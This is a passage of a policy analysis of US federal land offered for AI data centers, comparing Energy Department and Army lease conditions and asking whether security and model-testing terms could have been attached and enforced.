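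Trump's officials were willing to impose conditions on universities, states and government contractors, but treated developers' security and model testing as matters for cooperation. They may have seen the leading AI companies as partners in a contest with China and not wanted to burden them. The voluntary testing framework and the security partnerships with "willing" companies that followed in June 2026 fit this explanation, but the 2025 documents do not give it as the reason for dropping Biden's terms.

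### What the companies asked for

Much of what OpenAI requested appears in the administration's policy. In its March 13, 2025 submission for the Action Plan, OpenAI proposed that companies work with the government on AI risks on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, it wanted easier access to federal contracts and protection from state laws on frontier model security. Companies would still receive something in exchange for testing, but they could decline, and the government would offer legal relief instead of land.

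For construction, OpenAI asked for loans, guarantees, government purchase commitments, tax credits and exemptions from full environmental review. Trump's July order has a version of each. But OpenAI said the administration had already proposed the financing ideas, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom. The company did not mention Biden's data center order, but it suggested protections for model weights and vetting of staff at data centers in allied countries, so it did not oppose data center security rules in general.

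Anthropic, writing a week earlier, wanted policies closer to Biden's. It asked the government to preserve the institute and its agreements with developers, and to create new NIST security standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI. It also argued that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them. The two submissions differ enough that it is hard to speak of a single industry position.

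Anthropic also wanted federal land for data centers and their power plants, and a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It listed these requests separately from its security proposals and did not suggest offering the land in exchange for testing or better security. Instead, it proposed rewarding security through government purchasing. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic applauded the plan's faster permits and asked for transparency standards and strict export controls as next steps.

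These are two of the more than 10,000 submissions that the White House (2025) published, and companies also talk to officials in private. They show that one leading developer wanted voluntary testing, but they don't show that any company asked Trump to remove Biden's lease terms. Neither company defended those terms when it asked for help with construction, so the administration had little reason to expect opposition to removing them.

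## What the government asked for when it leased its land

Trump's July 2025 order left agencies free to write their own conditions into each lease. Since then, the Energy Department, the Army and the Air Force have offered developers land at about 20 sites. Most of the conditions they attached concern electricity, rent and cleanup.

The table lists the main projects, with their status in the latest public accounts.

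| Site | Chosen developer | Planned size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (Energy) | SB Energy | 10 gigawatts | Announced March 2026, lease unfinished in August |
| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy) | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 gigawatts | Announced July 2026, lease unfinished in August, completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy) | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Chosen for lease talks in July 2026 |
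| Idaho National Laboratory (Energy) | None known | 44,000 acres on offer | First bids due November 2025, outcome unclear |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Energy) | None | 245 acres on offer | Bids turned down for now, August 2026 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | 2.5 to 3 gigawatts | Exclusive talks from March 2026, first operation planned by September 2027 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Exclusive talks from March 2026, first operation planned by September 2029 |
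| Nine other offers of Army land | None yet | Depends on bids | Bids due January 18, 2027 |

### The Energy Department's nuclear sites

In July 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose four of the 16 sites on the department's April list, Idaho, Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Paducah. Officials then invited bids for each site separately. *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a comparison of the four offers by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes much the same terms for each. The developer takes the land "as is, where is", pays for the project, arranges its own grid connection and dismantles everything when the lease ends.

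Paducah has the most detailed public plan. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield will develop and run the data center, and the power company NextEra will build and own its electricity supply. The partners expect to invest more than $100 billion, which is believable because 1.8 gigawatts would cost about $85 billion at Foxconn's prices, leaving $15 billion or more for gas plants, batteries and power lines.

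But the schedule is slow. When the department asked companies for ideas in April 2025, it wanted its sites running by the end of 2027. It now expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, though parts of the campus may open earlier. The Paducah land is also awkward to build on. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) notes that the uranium plant closed in 2013 and that the department expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion.

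At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, picked the engineering contractor Amentum. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) describes a one-gigawatt data center with two gigawatts of its own generation, which would run first on natural gas and later on advanced nuclear reactors.

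The largest project is at Portsmouth, Ohio, which was not one of the four sites Wright chose. SB Energy, a developer backed by Japan's SoftBank, proposes a 10-gigawatt campus on and around another former uranium plant, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). That is more than Paducah, Savannah River and Fort Bliss combined. At Foxconn's prices the campus would cost about $470 billion, so the 10-gigawatt figure is best treated as an ambition until much more of the site is under construction.

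The other two sites have gone less well. At the Idaho site, the department offered about 44,000 acres and planned to name winners in December 2025. It kept accepting applications after the first deadline, but it is unclear what came of them. At Oak Ridge, it rejected the proposals it received by the December 2025 deadline. In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department wanted to concentrate on finishing the Portsmouth and Paducah leases. A spokesman did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

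Oak Ridge is one of the few clues to the government's bargaining position. Companies were willing to build there on the published terms, and officials were able to turn them away. This suggests officials could have asked the remaining bidders for somewhat more, though the Oak Ridge proposals are unpublished and may have been weak.

### The Army's three rounds

The Army uses enhanced use leases, which are long leases of land it wants to keep but does not need for now. The developer can pay rent in cash or services. In January 2026, the Army offered land on these terms at four bases: Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*) that these would be the first such leases for data centers on Army bases.

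Developers won the right to negotiate for land at two of the four bases. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the investment firm Carlyle won it for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, won it for 1,201 acres at Dugway.

The Army wants the Fort Bliss data center to begin operating by September 30, 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027. That looks optimistic because, in May, Army officials expected the environmental review to run until about the end of 2026. This would leave about nine months for construction, and even the fastest large sites have taken just over a year to build. El Paso's electric utility also said it had received no formal request for service, according to EnergyCapital HTX. A small first phase might still open on time.

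Developers were already coming to the El Paso area without federal land. The Texas Tribune (2026) counts Fort Bliss as the area's third major data center project, after a $10 billion Meta site and the New Mexico campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building. Some of the Fort Bliss capacity might therefore have been built nearby anyway, though three gigawatts is a lot of capacity to site anywhere.

In June, the Army sought bids for power plants alone. The U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* describes plants that would sell electricity to the commercial grid and secure independent power for the bases. Under the November offer, a bidder may propose a power plant with or without a data center, but the Army will reject any proposal for a data center alone.

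Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, which found no developer in the first round, are on the November list too, with stricter terms. The developer must build a power plant, and the lease runs for 25 years instead of 50, with a possible extension. The Army seems to think the bases are attractive enough that developers will accept more conditions, and the January bids will show whether it is right.

In October 2025, the Air Force also offered land at five bases, including Arnold in Tennessee and Edwards in California, according to its *AI Data Centers FAQ*.

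The Interior Department has not yet offered leases. In September 2026 it asked state land directors to look for suitable public land, and no lease terms appear to have followed. Any terms it sets may matter more than the military's, because open public land has no guarded gate or base commander already controlling who comes in.

### What each offer demanded

In the next table, "absent" means that people who studied the solicitations reported that the term is missing. "Not found" means only that the public notices and published accounts do not mention it. The Army attached more than a dozen documents to its January offer, including a sample lease, and a term marked "not found" could be in one of them.

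| Condition | Energy Department, four sites, autumn 2025 | Army, four bases, January 2026 | Army, nine bases, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Developer arranges grid connection and adds new generation, alone or with a partner | Bidder describes its needs | Developer must build a power plant that can supply the base for 14 days |
| Water | Efficiency is an aim at Idaho | Bidder describes its needs | Net use of zero or better, avoiding aquifers |
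| Other customers' electricity costs | Not found, but promised later at Paducah and Savannah River | Not found | Not found |
| Decommissioning | Developer pays | Developer restores the land | Developer restores the land |
| Foreign ownership | Invitation to "U.S. companies", ownership limits not found | Not found | Not found |
| Cybersecurity | Not found | Plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks | Preference for sites built for Top Secret work |
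| Computing for the government | Absent as a requirement, bidders may offer it | Optional, as a way to pay rent | Not found |
| Testing of models | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The U.S. Army's January offer left bidders little room to negotiate. Its official notice, *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), states that "substantive lease terms and clauses are not subject to further negotiation". The Army left the rent open to discussion with a winner, and it later described its talks with Carlyle and CyrusOne as settling "lease and other terms". Still, an agency that can offer every bidder the same lease can add a clause without bargaining with each company separately.

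The developers had to fund these projects themselves. The Army would accept only projects that were viable without any contribution from it. At Idaho, the Energy Department encouraged bidders to look into its loan programs. According to a summary of the offer by the law firm Holland & Knight, talks with the loan offices would not influence any lease. This separation protects the competition from favoritism, but it also weakens the government's bargaining position, because neither the leasing officials nor the loan officials can offer a developer both a site and a loan in exchange for a commitment.

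The only hint of a rule on foreign ownership is in the Energy Department's invitations. The department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), for Idaho, and *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), for Paducah, both invite proposals from American companies. An American company can still have foreign backers, as SB Energy does. Investment funds like those behind CyrusOne pool money from many investors, and the public documents don't show whether the Army asked who those investors are. Biden's abandoned lease terms would have required developers to disclose their investors.

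The Army's security demands are more substantial. In January, it required bidders to explain how they would reduce cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. In November, its first choice became a hardened, physically isolated campus that meets ICD 705, the federal standard for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues built their draft of the SL5 standard on the same kind of rules, so such a campus would start much closer to SL5 than an ordinary data center would.

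But the Army wants these campuses for Top Secret work, so a developer with no such customer has little reason to build one. The Army's second choice is a large commercial site for AI. In J News Network's account, the main target for those sites is energy efficiency, with total power no more than 1.15 times what the computing equipment uses. Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.4. A site that held to 1.15 even on the hottest days could run about a fifth more chips on the same power than one at 1.4, so the target would, if anything, add compute.

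### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The condition officials advertise most is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House commitment that new data centers will not raise other people's electricity bills. At Paducah, the Energy Department applies it by requiring more power than the data center needs. NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries for a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and the surplus would go to the regional grid.

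The surplus is smaller than it sounds. Batteries only store electricity, so over a whole day the campus depends on the gas plants, whose capacity exceeds its maximum demand by only 0.2 gigawatts. If a tenth of the gas capacity were down for repairs while every chip was running, nothing would be left for the grid. Batteries could help for a few hours but would then have to recharge. On most days the data center will draw less than its maximum, so the grid should still get some power.

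Customers' bills also depend on the contract between the campus and the local electricity cooperatives. The Kentucky Public Service Commission has to approve that contract, so state regulators will check the promise about bills. The NNSA relies on the same idea at Savannah River, with on-site generation twice the data center's power demand.

The pledge is expensive for developers. SemiAnalysis estimates that on-site power costs $5 billion per gigawatt, which would put the gas plants at Paducah at around $10 billion, before batteries. Brookfield and NextEra accepted that cost, which shows that an expensive condition doesn't always drive developers away.

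It is weaker evidence about safety conditions, because a developer that builds its own power plant can open a data center without waiting years for a grid connection. Testing a model or guarding its weights against a foreign intelligence service brings less immediate benefit, even if it costs far less than a gas plant.

Politics probably explains much of the choice. Voters often complain that data centers raise their electricity bills, which they see every month. The House also passed a Ratepayer Protection Act almost unanimously, according to ExecutiveGov. No comparable group of voters near any of these sites is pushing for model testing.

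### Rent in the form of computing

The Army plans to receive computing capacity as rent at Fort Bliss and Dugway. A spokesperson explained in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* that Carlyle and CyrusOne would finance, build and run the data centers, and the Army would receive "a key portion" of the computing for military use. The companies could sell the rest commercially. One Army official listed drone swarms, advanced simulations and real-time analysis among the military uses.

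By law, the services must be worth at least the fair market rent of the land, which the Army sets by appraisal. That minimum may not buy much computing. If the land at Fort Bliss were worth $10,000 an acre a year (an invented figure), the rent would be about $14 million a year, or $69 million over five years, roughly the useful life of a generation of chips. At Foxconn's $9.1 million per rack, that would pay for seven or eight of the more than 10,000 racks in a three-gigawatt site, before any charge for electricity or staff. To pay for 1 percent of the racks, the rent would have to be about $140,000 an acre a year.

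A "key portion" therefore either means much more than the legal minimum or exaggerates a small share. The appraisal could be high, since land with permission for a huge data center is worth far more than desert, and the Army said in January that it wanted to maximize its financial return. Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen worries instead about a "sweetheart deal" below market rates. Nobody outside the talks can tell which is closer to the truth without seeing the lease.

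The Energy Department asked for less. At its Idaho site, it wanted rent mainly in cash, and bidders could choose whether to discuss providing computing. Perkins Coie found that the department did not seek to buy goods or services in any of the four solicitations.

Because the government is paid in computing, it has an interest in the data center's success and in the security of at least the part that runs military work. The arrangement does not let officials see what other customers are doing on the remaining chips. Officials could in principle use the Army's share to test frontier models, but the spokesperson described it as support for "warfighting needs".

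### Backup power and the fence at Fort Bliss

The military also wants its bases protected against blackouts. Under the November offer, a developer's power plant must be able to restore electricity to the base within an hour of a grid failure and keep it going for at least 14 days. This is demanding for a gas plant, which would need another fuel source if the same emergency cut off its pipeline. Cook reports that new Pentagon rules will require most bases to be able to run independently for much longer, at least three months.

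The Air Force requires its developers only to offer power, whereas the Army's must be able to deliver it. If a developer builds its own power source, the base gets the first chance to take the electricity during an outage, and the two sides negotiate separately over any power the base obtains, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*.

Security for the data center is less settled. On May 21, Representative Veronica Escobar (2026), whose district includes El Paso, wrote to Army Secretary Dan Driscoll that Army representatives had said the anti-terrorism and force protection assessments for Fort Bliss were not yet complete. The Army had chosen Carlyle two months earlier. Escobar pointed out that the site is beside the base's fence and close to homes, and asked for a classified briefing on the threats and plans to address them.

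The location matters because a guarded perimeter is one of the few security advantages a military base has over private land. A building next to the fence benefits less from it than one in the middle of the base, since an attacker with a drone or a rifle would not have to get past a gate. Fort Bliss is larger than Rhode Island, and Escobar found it hard to believe that the base had no better spot. Army representatives told her that sites farther inside could interfere with training and testing.

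The Army does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Its spokesperson told Truthout that limiting the effect on neighbors was a main criterion in choosing the developers and that a detailed environmental review had to come before any final lease, but neither point concerns the security assessment.

In June, Escobar then secured legislative language directing the defense secretary to assess such projects and brief Congress before physical construction begins, according to Capitol Releases. The assessment would cover energy, water, siting and physical security. It could delay construction if the Pentagon started it late, but it would not by itself require a developer to change anything. The Capitol Releases summary does not mention model testing or the theft of model weights.

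### Tenants and inspectors

The companies negotiating for these sites are mostly investors, builders and power companies. The announcements for Paducah, Savannah River, Fort Bliss and Dugway do not name an AI developer that will use the chips. Biden's order was written for companies that planned to train frontier models on the site themselves. If the Army put a testing clause in Carlyle's lease, the clause would bind Carlyle, which has no frontier model to test. It would apply to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic only if Carlyle had to include the same clause in its contracts with customers.

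Federal ownership could still make oversight easier. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) advises developers that the government may keep inspection rights on federal land, and that projects must often follow federal security rules during construction and operation. On private land, an official would usually need a specific law or a warrant to enter. But a right to inspect a building for fire safety or contamination does not automatically include a right to read training logs.

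Few of these leases are signed, and none of the final terms for the projects above are public. Negotiators could still add security or testing conditions before signing, or drop some of the conditions in the solicitations. Congress or the press may eventually obtain the leases, as usually happens with large federal deals. For now, the solicitations are better evidence of what agencies wanted than of the final terms.

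Many of the sites may never train a frontier model. The Energy Department invited projects for training or running finished models at its Idaho site, and the Army's planned uses at Fort Bliss mostly involve running models. Officials would have little reason to test models at a site that only runs them for users, because the developer could do the tests anywhere. But the site would still hold a copy of the weights of every model it runs, so protecting them from theft would matter almost as much as at a training site.

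## Whether safety conditions could have been attached and enforced

The public terms for federal sites cover power, rent and cleanup, but not model testing. Officials may have thought they had no legal power to require it. An agency can impose only the conditions that a statute allows. Statutes leave agencies wide discretion over leases and very little over permits, and only Congress can put terms on a tax break.

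### What a landlord can ask

Section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets a military secretary lease out spare land on any terms the secretary thinks will promote national defense or serve the public interest. Because the test is the secretary's own judgment, a company would struggle to convince a court that the secretary lacked authority to include a clause on guarding model weights or testing a model's hacking ability. Either clause is more closely linked to national defense than the Army's rule on water use at its nine bases.

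The tenant's rent can be services connected with what it does on the land. The Army plans to collect rent in computing this way, and it could also have accepted access to models for testing, though no agency appears to have tried this.

The Energy Department relies mainly on section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets it lease property and doesn't list terms that a lease must or must not include. Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones*, the long version of Fist's proposal, warns that courts reviewing the department's power to buy property under the same section have looked for a clear link to the Act's purposes, which are mostly nuclear. A company could argue that a testing clause in a lease lacks that link, although it would be objecting to a lease it had chosen to sign, on land it had asked for.

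The Department of Energy also told companies in April 2025 that it might grant easements instead of leases. An easement gives someone a right to use land without renting it. In section 161q, Congress has already authorized officials to cancel an easement if the holder breaks its terms or leaves it unused for two years.

### What Oak Ridge bidders had to accept

The Energy Department used its power as a landlord to set strict conditions on foreign influence. Its press releases invited "U.S. companies" and gave few details, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which contains the full terms for Oak Ridge, required bidders to have majority American ownership and control. Bidders also had to disclose their foreign connections and report any change within 15 business days throughout the lease. The department could order a person or company off the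 project, or end the lease if it could not reduce the risk enough, and nobody could appeal its decision.

The draft clauses attached to the request go further. A tenant might have to give advance notice of new directors, loans from lenders in a "foreign country of concern" such as China, and equipment running code written there. It would also have to tell the department before anyone from such a country got physical or remote access to the project's equipment.

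These rules cover most of what Biden's abandoned lease terms would have required of investors, and some are tougher. Perkins Coie found the department's four offers broadly alike, so the other three probably contain similar rules. The department demanded investor checks at Oak Ridge under Trump's own order and still received more proposals than it accepted, which is better evidence that such checks were feasible than any legal argument.

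The Oak Ridge terms also let officials enter the property at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency, for any purpose compatible with the tenant's use of it. Entry alone doesn't show an inspector which model is being trained, so the lease would have to require the tenant to keep records of large training runs and let officials read them.

The Oak Ridge terms also suggest two ways to reach AI developers when the tenant is only a builder or an investor. A tenant could not sublease without written approval, which the department could refuse for any justifiable reason. Officials could therefore have required an AI developer that wanted to rent a building there to sign a testing agreement first. This would not cover developers that only bought computing time, since they would not be subleasing. To reach them, officials could require the tenant to put a testing clause in its contracts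 with computing customers, just as the draft terms require it to copy the kickback clause into all its subcontracts.

Safety conditions would be harder to enforce than to attach. Under section 2667, a lease must let the secretary revoke it at any time, unless the secretary decides that omitting this power is better for defense or the public. No bank will lend tens of billions of dollars against a building that the Army could reclaim at any time, so on a large site the secretary will almost certainly give the power up. CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission* notes that the military's proposed deals raise lending questions that ordinary property deals do not. The secretary would still have a narrower right to evict a tenant for serious breaches, but it's hard to imagine officials closing a $47 billion data center over a failed security inspection.

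Officials would be more likely to use a smaller penalty. Oak Ridge tenants had to post a bond to cover the cost of clearing the site. Officials could ask for a second bond and keep part of it each time the company fails an inspection.

### Why permits give officials so little

Faster permits are the main thing Trump's order offers to projects on private land, but permits are a poor place to attach safety conditions. Federal environmental review comes from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study a project's effects before they approve it. As the Institute for Progress points out, NEPA is procedural and sets no standards for projects to meet. A NEPA review, however long, gives officials no right to ask what AI models a data center trains.

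Other permits come with standards, but those standards cover water, air or wildlife. If an official made a Clean Water Act permit depend on the developer testing its models for biological weapons knowledge, the developer would sue and probably win, because the test has nothing to do with water. An exemption from environmental review can't easily carry such a condition either, because it depends on a project's environmental effects, which are the same whether or not the developer tests its models. Grid regulators have a similar problem, since their job is to keep supply reliable and treat customers fairly.

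The president had more freedom over which projects got faster permits. Trump defined a qualifying project in his order, and he could have required every data center to submit a security plan to qualify. A company that refused would still have received its permits, only more slowly, so the government's leverage would have depended on how much time the faster process saved the developer.

The Institute for Progress also proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets a president steer industry toward defense needs. The act's lending powers apply "without regard to the limitations of existing law", which might let officials skip NEPA review for a company that accepted security duties. But agencies have so far carried out NEPA reviews for every project under the act, as federal regulations require. A developer who skipped the review would risk billions of dollars on an untested reading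 of the law.

### Loans, tax breaks and purchases

A lender can usually set more terms than a permitting office. Energy Department loans can reach $1 billion or more, with no upper limit, and the law already bars companies with certain ties to China and other rivals from receiving loans of $10 million or more from the department. Nothing obvious stops its loan office from asking a borrower to protect model weights. But the office finances power plants, grids and factories, so the likely borrower at a site like Paducah is the power company, which has no model weights.

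Another rule generally bars the main loan guarantee program from supporting a project that benefits from other federal help, including a lease of federal land. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's Oak Ridge request, a lease is exempt only if the tenant pays market value for the land, entirely in cash. The Army's plan to accept computing as rent could therefore make a developer ineligible for a loan guarantee. A testing requirement might do the same if a lawyer could argue that it was part of the payment, so officials would have to write it as a rule for using the land.

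Lending under the Defense Production Act doesn't depend on this program, which is one reason the Institute for Progress likes it. Nobody had used that authority for AI data centers when the proposal came out in early 2025, and Congress would have to provide the money.

Congress can add a testing requirement to a tax break, but the Treasury can't add one of its own, because any company that meets the criteria in the tax code gets the break. When Congress created a tax credit for chip factories in 2022, it required companies to repay the credit if they significantly expanded chipmaking in China within ten years.

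Purchase agreements have the strongest enforcement. A company that sells computing to the government typically has to meet cybersecurity standards, report incidents and open its records to auditors, according to Perkins Coie. If it lies about this, it can face a fraud suit under the False Claims Act or a ban on federal contracts, which companies take seriously. But the usual terms protect the government's data, so officials would have to write new ones to cover a developer's unreleased model.

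The military also can't include a large purchase in a land lease, because Section 2667 caps what it may commit to pay a tenant under such a lease at $500,000 a year. At Foxconn's $9.1 million per rack, spread over five years, that would cover about a quarter of one rack. A large purchase needs its own contract and budget.

### How earlier conditions fared

The best precedent is the CHIPS Act. Companies that receive its subsidies may not significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China or other countries of concern for ten years. The rules also limit joint research with companies from those countries. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Commerce Finalizes National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023), adding a production line or cleanroom that raises a plant's capacity by more than 10 percent breaks the rule on expansion. Every recipient must sign a binding agreement,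 and the U.S. Department of Commerce can take back the entire award if the recipient violates it.

TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all took awards on these terms, although all three have factories in China. The department does not appear to have reclaimed any award for a breach, which probably means that the recipients have complied. A new factory in China is hard to hide, and recipients could lose billions of dollars. A federal land lease lacks both advantages, because the government hands over no cash that it could take back and outsiders cannot see whether a company has skipped a safety test.

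Conditions that the department was freer to drop did not last as long. Intel signed its agreement in November 2024. The following August, the government converted $5.7 billion of unpaid grants and $3.2 billion from a military chip program into an $8.9 billion stake in Intel. As part of the deal, the department dropped Intel's construction milestones, some workforce terms and a requirement to share unusually high cash flow. ChannelNews' *CHIPS Act Requirements for Intel Waived* reports that Intel only had to show it had already spent $7.9 billion on eligible projects.

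Intel's amended CHIPS Act deal kept the limits on expansion abroad and the ban on spending the money on dividends and share buybacks, according to Reuters' *Intel amends CHIPS Act deal with US Commerce Department* (2025). Congress had written both into the act, whereas the department had created the dropped cash-flow requirement itself. This is only one company, and the government received 274.6 million shares as part of the deal, so it did not simply give the terms away. Still, a testing duty that existed only in a lease could be removed the same way, by agreement between the two parties.

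In 2009, the government also required every company that received a Smart Grid Investment Grant to put a comprehensive cybersecurity plan in place. The Institute for Progress reasonably uses this example to show that such conditions are normal, but it gives no evidence on how well the plans worked.

Trump's December 2025 order used conditions on federal money to discourage state AI regulation. It told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. California's law on frontier developers took effect the next month anyway, and it is unclear whether any state has lost money or changed a law because of the threat.

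The threat is also legally weak. Congress created the program to bring internet service to places that lack it. In Trump's first term, several federal courts stopped the Justice Department from making police grants depend on help with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorized the condition. A testing clause in a military lease would have a stronger legal basis, since Congress has told the secretary to set the terms.

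### When a developer would walk away

Even a lawful condition has no effect if developers can avoid it by building elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that a campus will earn $10 billion a year and that meeting the security and testing conditions costs $500 million. If a federal site gets power six months sooner than a private one, the head start is worth about $5 billion, so the developer accepts the conditions. If the federal site is no faster, the developer builds on private land and avoids them.

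The table adds the possibility that the conditions themselves cause delay, for example through a security review at the end of construction.

| Head start from the federal site | Delay caused by the conditions | Value of the time saved | Gain after paying $500 million | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | $5 billion | $4.5 billion | Federal site |
| 6 months | 3 months | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | Federal site |
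| 2 months | None | $1.7 billion | $1.2 billion | Federal site |
| 2 months | 3 months | −$0.8 billion | −$1.3 billion | Private land |
| None | None | $0 | −$0.5 billion | Private land |

At the $10 billion a year assumed here, conditions costing $500 million are worth about 18 days of operation, so a developer should accept quite expensive conditions for a modest head start. The Carnegie Endowment's estimate of the cost of delay, scaled up to a gigawatt, is half as large, but a six-month head start would still be worth five times the cost of the conditions. Conditions that take time to meet would ruin the bargain.

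The weak point is that the head start might not materialize. Perkins Coie warns that building on federal land might be harder and slower than data centers need, and the Paducah campus won't be finished until 2031. Trump's changes to environmental rules might not survive in court either. Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth* (2026) reports that advocacy groups were likely to challenge them, though none had sued over the July 2025 order by March 2026. So in 2025, a developer with a good site in Texas had little reason to accept many conditions from the government.

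That has probably changed. Texas and New York paused permits for large data centers in 2026, and most Americans now oppose having one nearby. Local zoning rules do not apply to federal property, as the Energy Department reminded bidders at Oak Ridge. Each new local moratorium makes federal land more valuable and gives federal officials more to bargain with.

A developer could also accept conditions at a federal site and train its riskiest model elsewhere. Biden's testing term partly dealt with this by covering any model that ran on the site, wherever it was trained. A stricter clause could cover all of the company's frontier models, but developers would resist that much more because a lease for one campus would then restrict the whole company.

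### Proposals to trade speed for security

The Institute for Progress made the fullest case for such a trade. It proposed "special compute zones", where the government would help companies build AI campuses of at least 5 gigawatts. Officials would speed up permits, help finance power plants and use the Defense Production Act to move data centers up the queue for turbines and transformers. In return, companies would have to protect their sites, staff, hardware and networks against the most capable attackers.

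The proposal is based on the low cost of electricity relative to chips. Using figures for an older Nvidia chip, the institute estimates that a chip costs about $11,250 a year over a four-year life and that the electricity to run it costs about 5 percent of that. Developers therefore care far more about getting power quickly than getting it cheaply, and the government can offer speed at little cost to taxpayers.

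The institute thought Biden's security terms were too weak. It wanted companies to meet more federal standards, including the top level of the Pentagon's certification for contractors, but admitted that even these would not stop the best attackers. It therefore also wanted intelligence agencies to screen staff, track chip shipments and try to break into the data centers to find weak spots. Companies can't easily buy that kind of help, so offering it might persuade some developers to accept the conditions even where the land saves them no time.

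Officials would have to choose the standards carefully, though. If OpenAI is right that approval for federal cloud work takes 12 to 18 months, a developer that had to wait for it after construction would lose at least $10 billion in the example above, far more than the head start is worth. To avoid that delay, they would have to approve the design early and inspect the work during construction.

The plan also deals almost entirely with theft. It doesn't require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, so a developer could meet every condition and still train a model that helps people make biological weapons.

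### The case against conditions

An article in C3 News Magazine supporting the buildout argues that on federal sites, getting power quickly should take priority over other goals. It also proposes special compute zones where the Energy Department could override other authorities on siting and permits. The government would reward companies for reaching milestones, starting with 5 megawatts within six months.

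Only some safety conditions would cause delay. Concern about delay is a good reason to reject a long approval process at the end of construction, but not to reject staff vetting, investor disclosure or a testing agreement.

A more serious objection is that once the government attaches conditions, many groups want to add their own. Biden's order covered clean energy, American-made chips and wages as well as security. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes prohibiting oil, gas and nuclear power for data centers on federal land, which would rule out the gas plants at Paducah and the reactors planned for Savannah River. Each demand may have merit, but together they can make a federal site worthless to a developer. They also put the security conditions at risk. The White House cited climate and diversity rules as its reason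 for scrapping Biden's whole order, including the security terms.

Supporters of conditions can answer this by keeping the list short and limiting it to risks that come from the AI itself. Writing the terms into a standard lease like the Army's would also help.

The last common objection is that such conditions end with the administration that wrote them. Biden's lasted six months, but he never signed a lease. A president can revoke an executive order overnight, while a signed lease binds both parties for its full term, which is 25 years at the Army's nine bases. A later administration that disliked a testing clause would have to waive it site by site or quietly stop enforcing it. It would more likely stop enforcing it, which no lease can prevent.

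### What officials could do and what needed Congress

| Condition | Possible without a new law? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards for the site | Yes, in a lease, loan or purchase contract | No federal standard for AI data centers exists yet |
| Disclosure of investors | Yes, and the Energy Department required it at Oak Ridge | Customers who only buy computing time may escape it |
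| Agreement to let CAISI test models | Yes, in a lease that the landlord must pass on to AI tenants | A developer can train elsewhere, and a bad result has no consequence |
| Reports on large training runs | Yes, Biden used the Defense Production Act for this in 2023 | A new president can cancel it, as Trump did |
| Testing duties tied to tax breaks or environmental permits | No | Agencies can't add conditions that Congress did not authorize |
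| Testing by every frontier developer, on any land | No | Congress has not passed such a law |
| Power to block a dangerous model's release in the United States | No | Congress has not passed such a law |

The conditions officials could have imposed mostly resemble those in Biden's order, so legal limits don't explain why the later leases left out model testing. Officials could also have written a lease that barred a tenant from releasing a model after a bad test result, but the ban would have been nearly useless because the developer could copy the weights to a private data center and release the model from there.

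Developers could not avoid a nationwide law by moving to private land, but the law would still need penalties large enough to deter violations. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would fine a developer that skipped testing at least $1 million a day. A campus that earns $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day, so its owner could break the law and lose less than 4 percent of revenue to the minimum fine.
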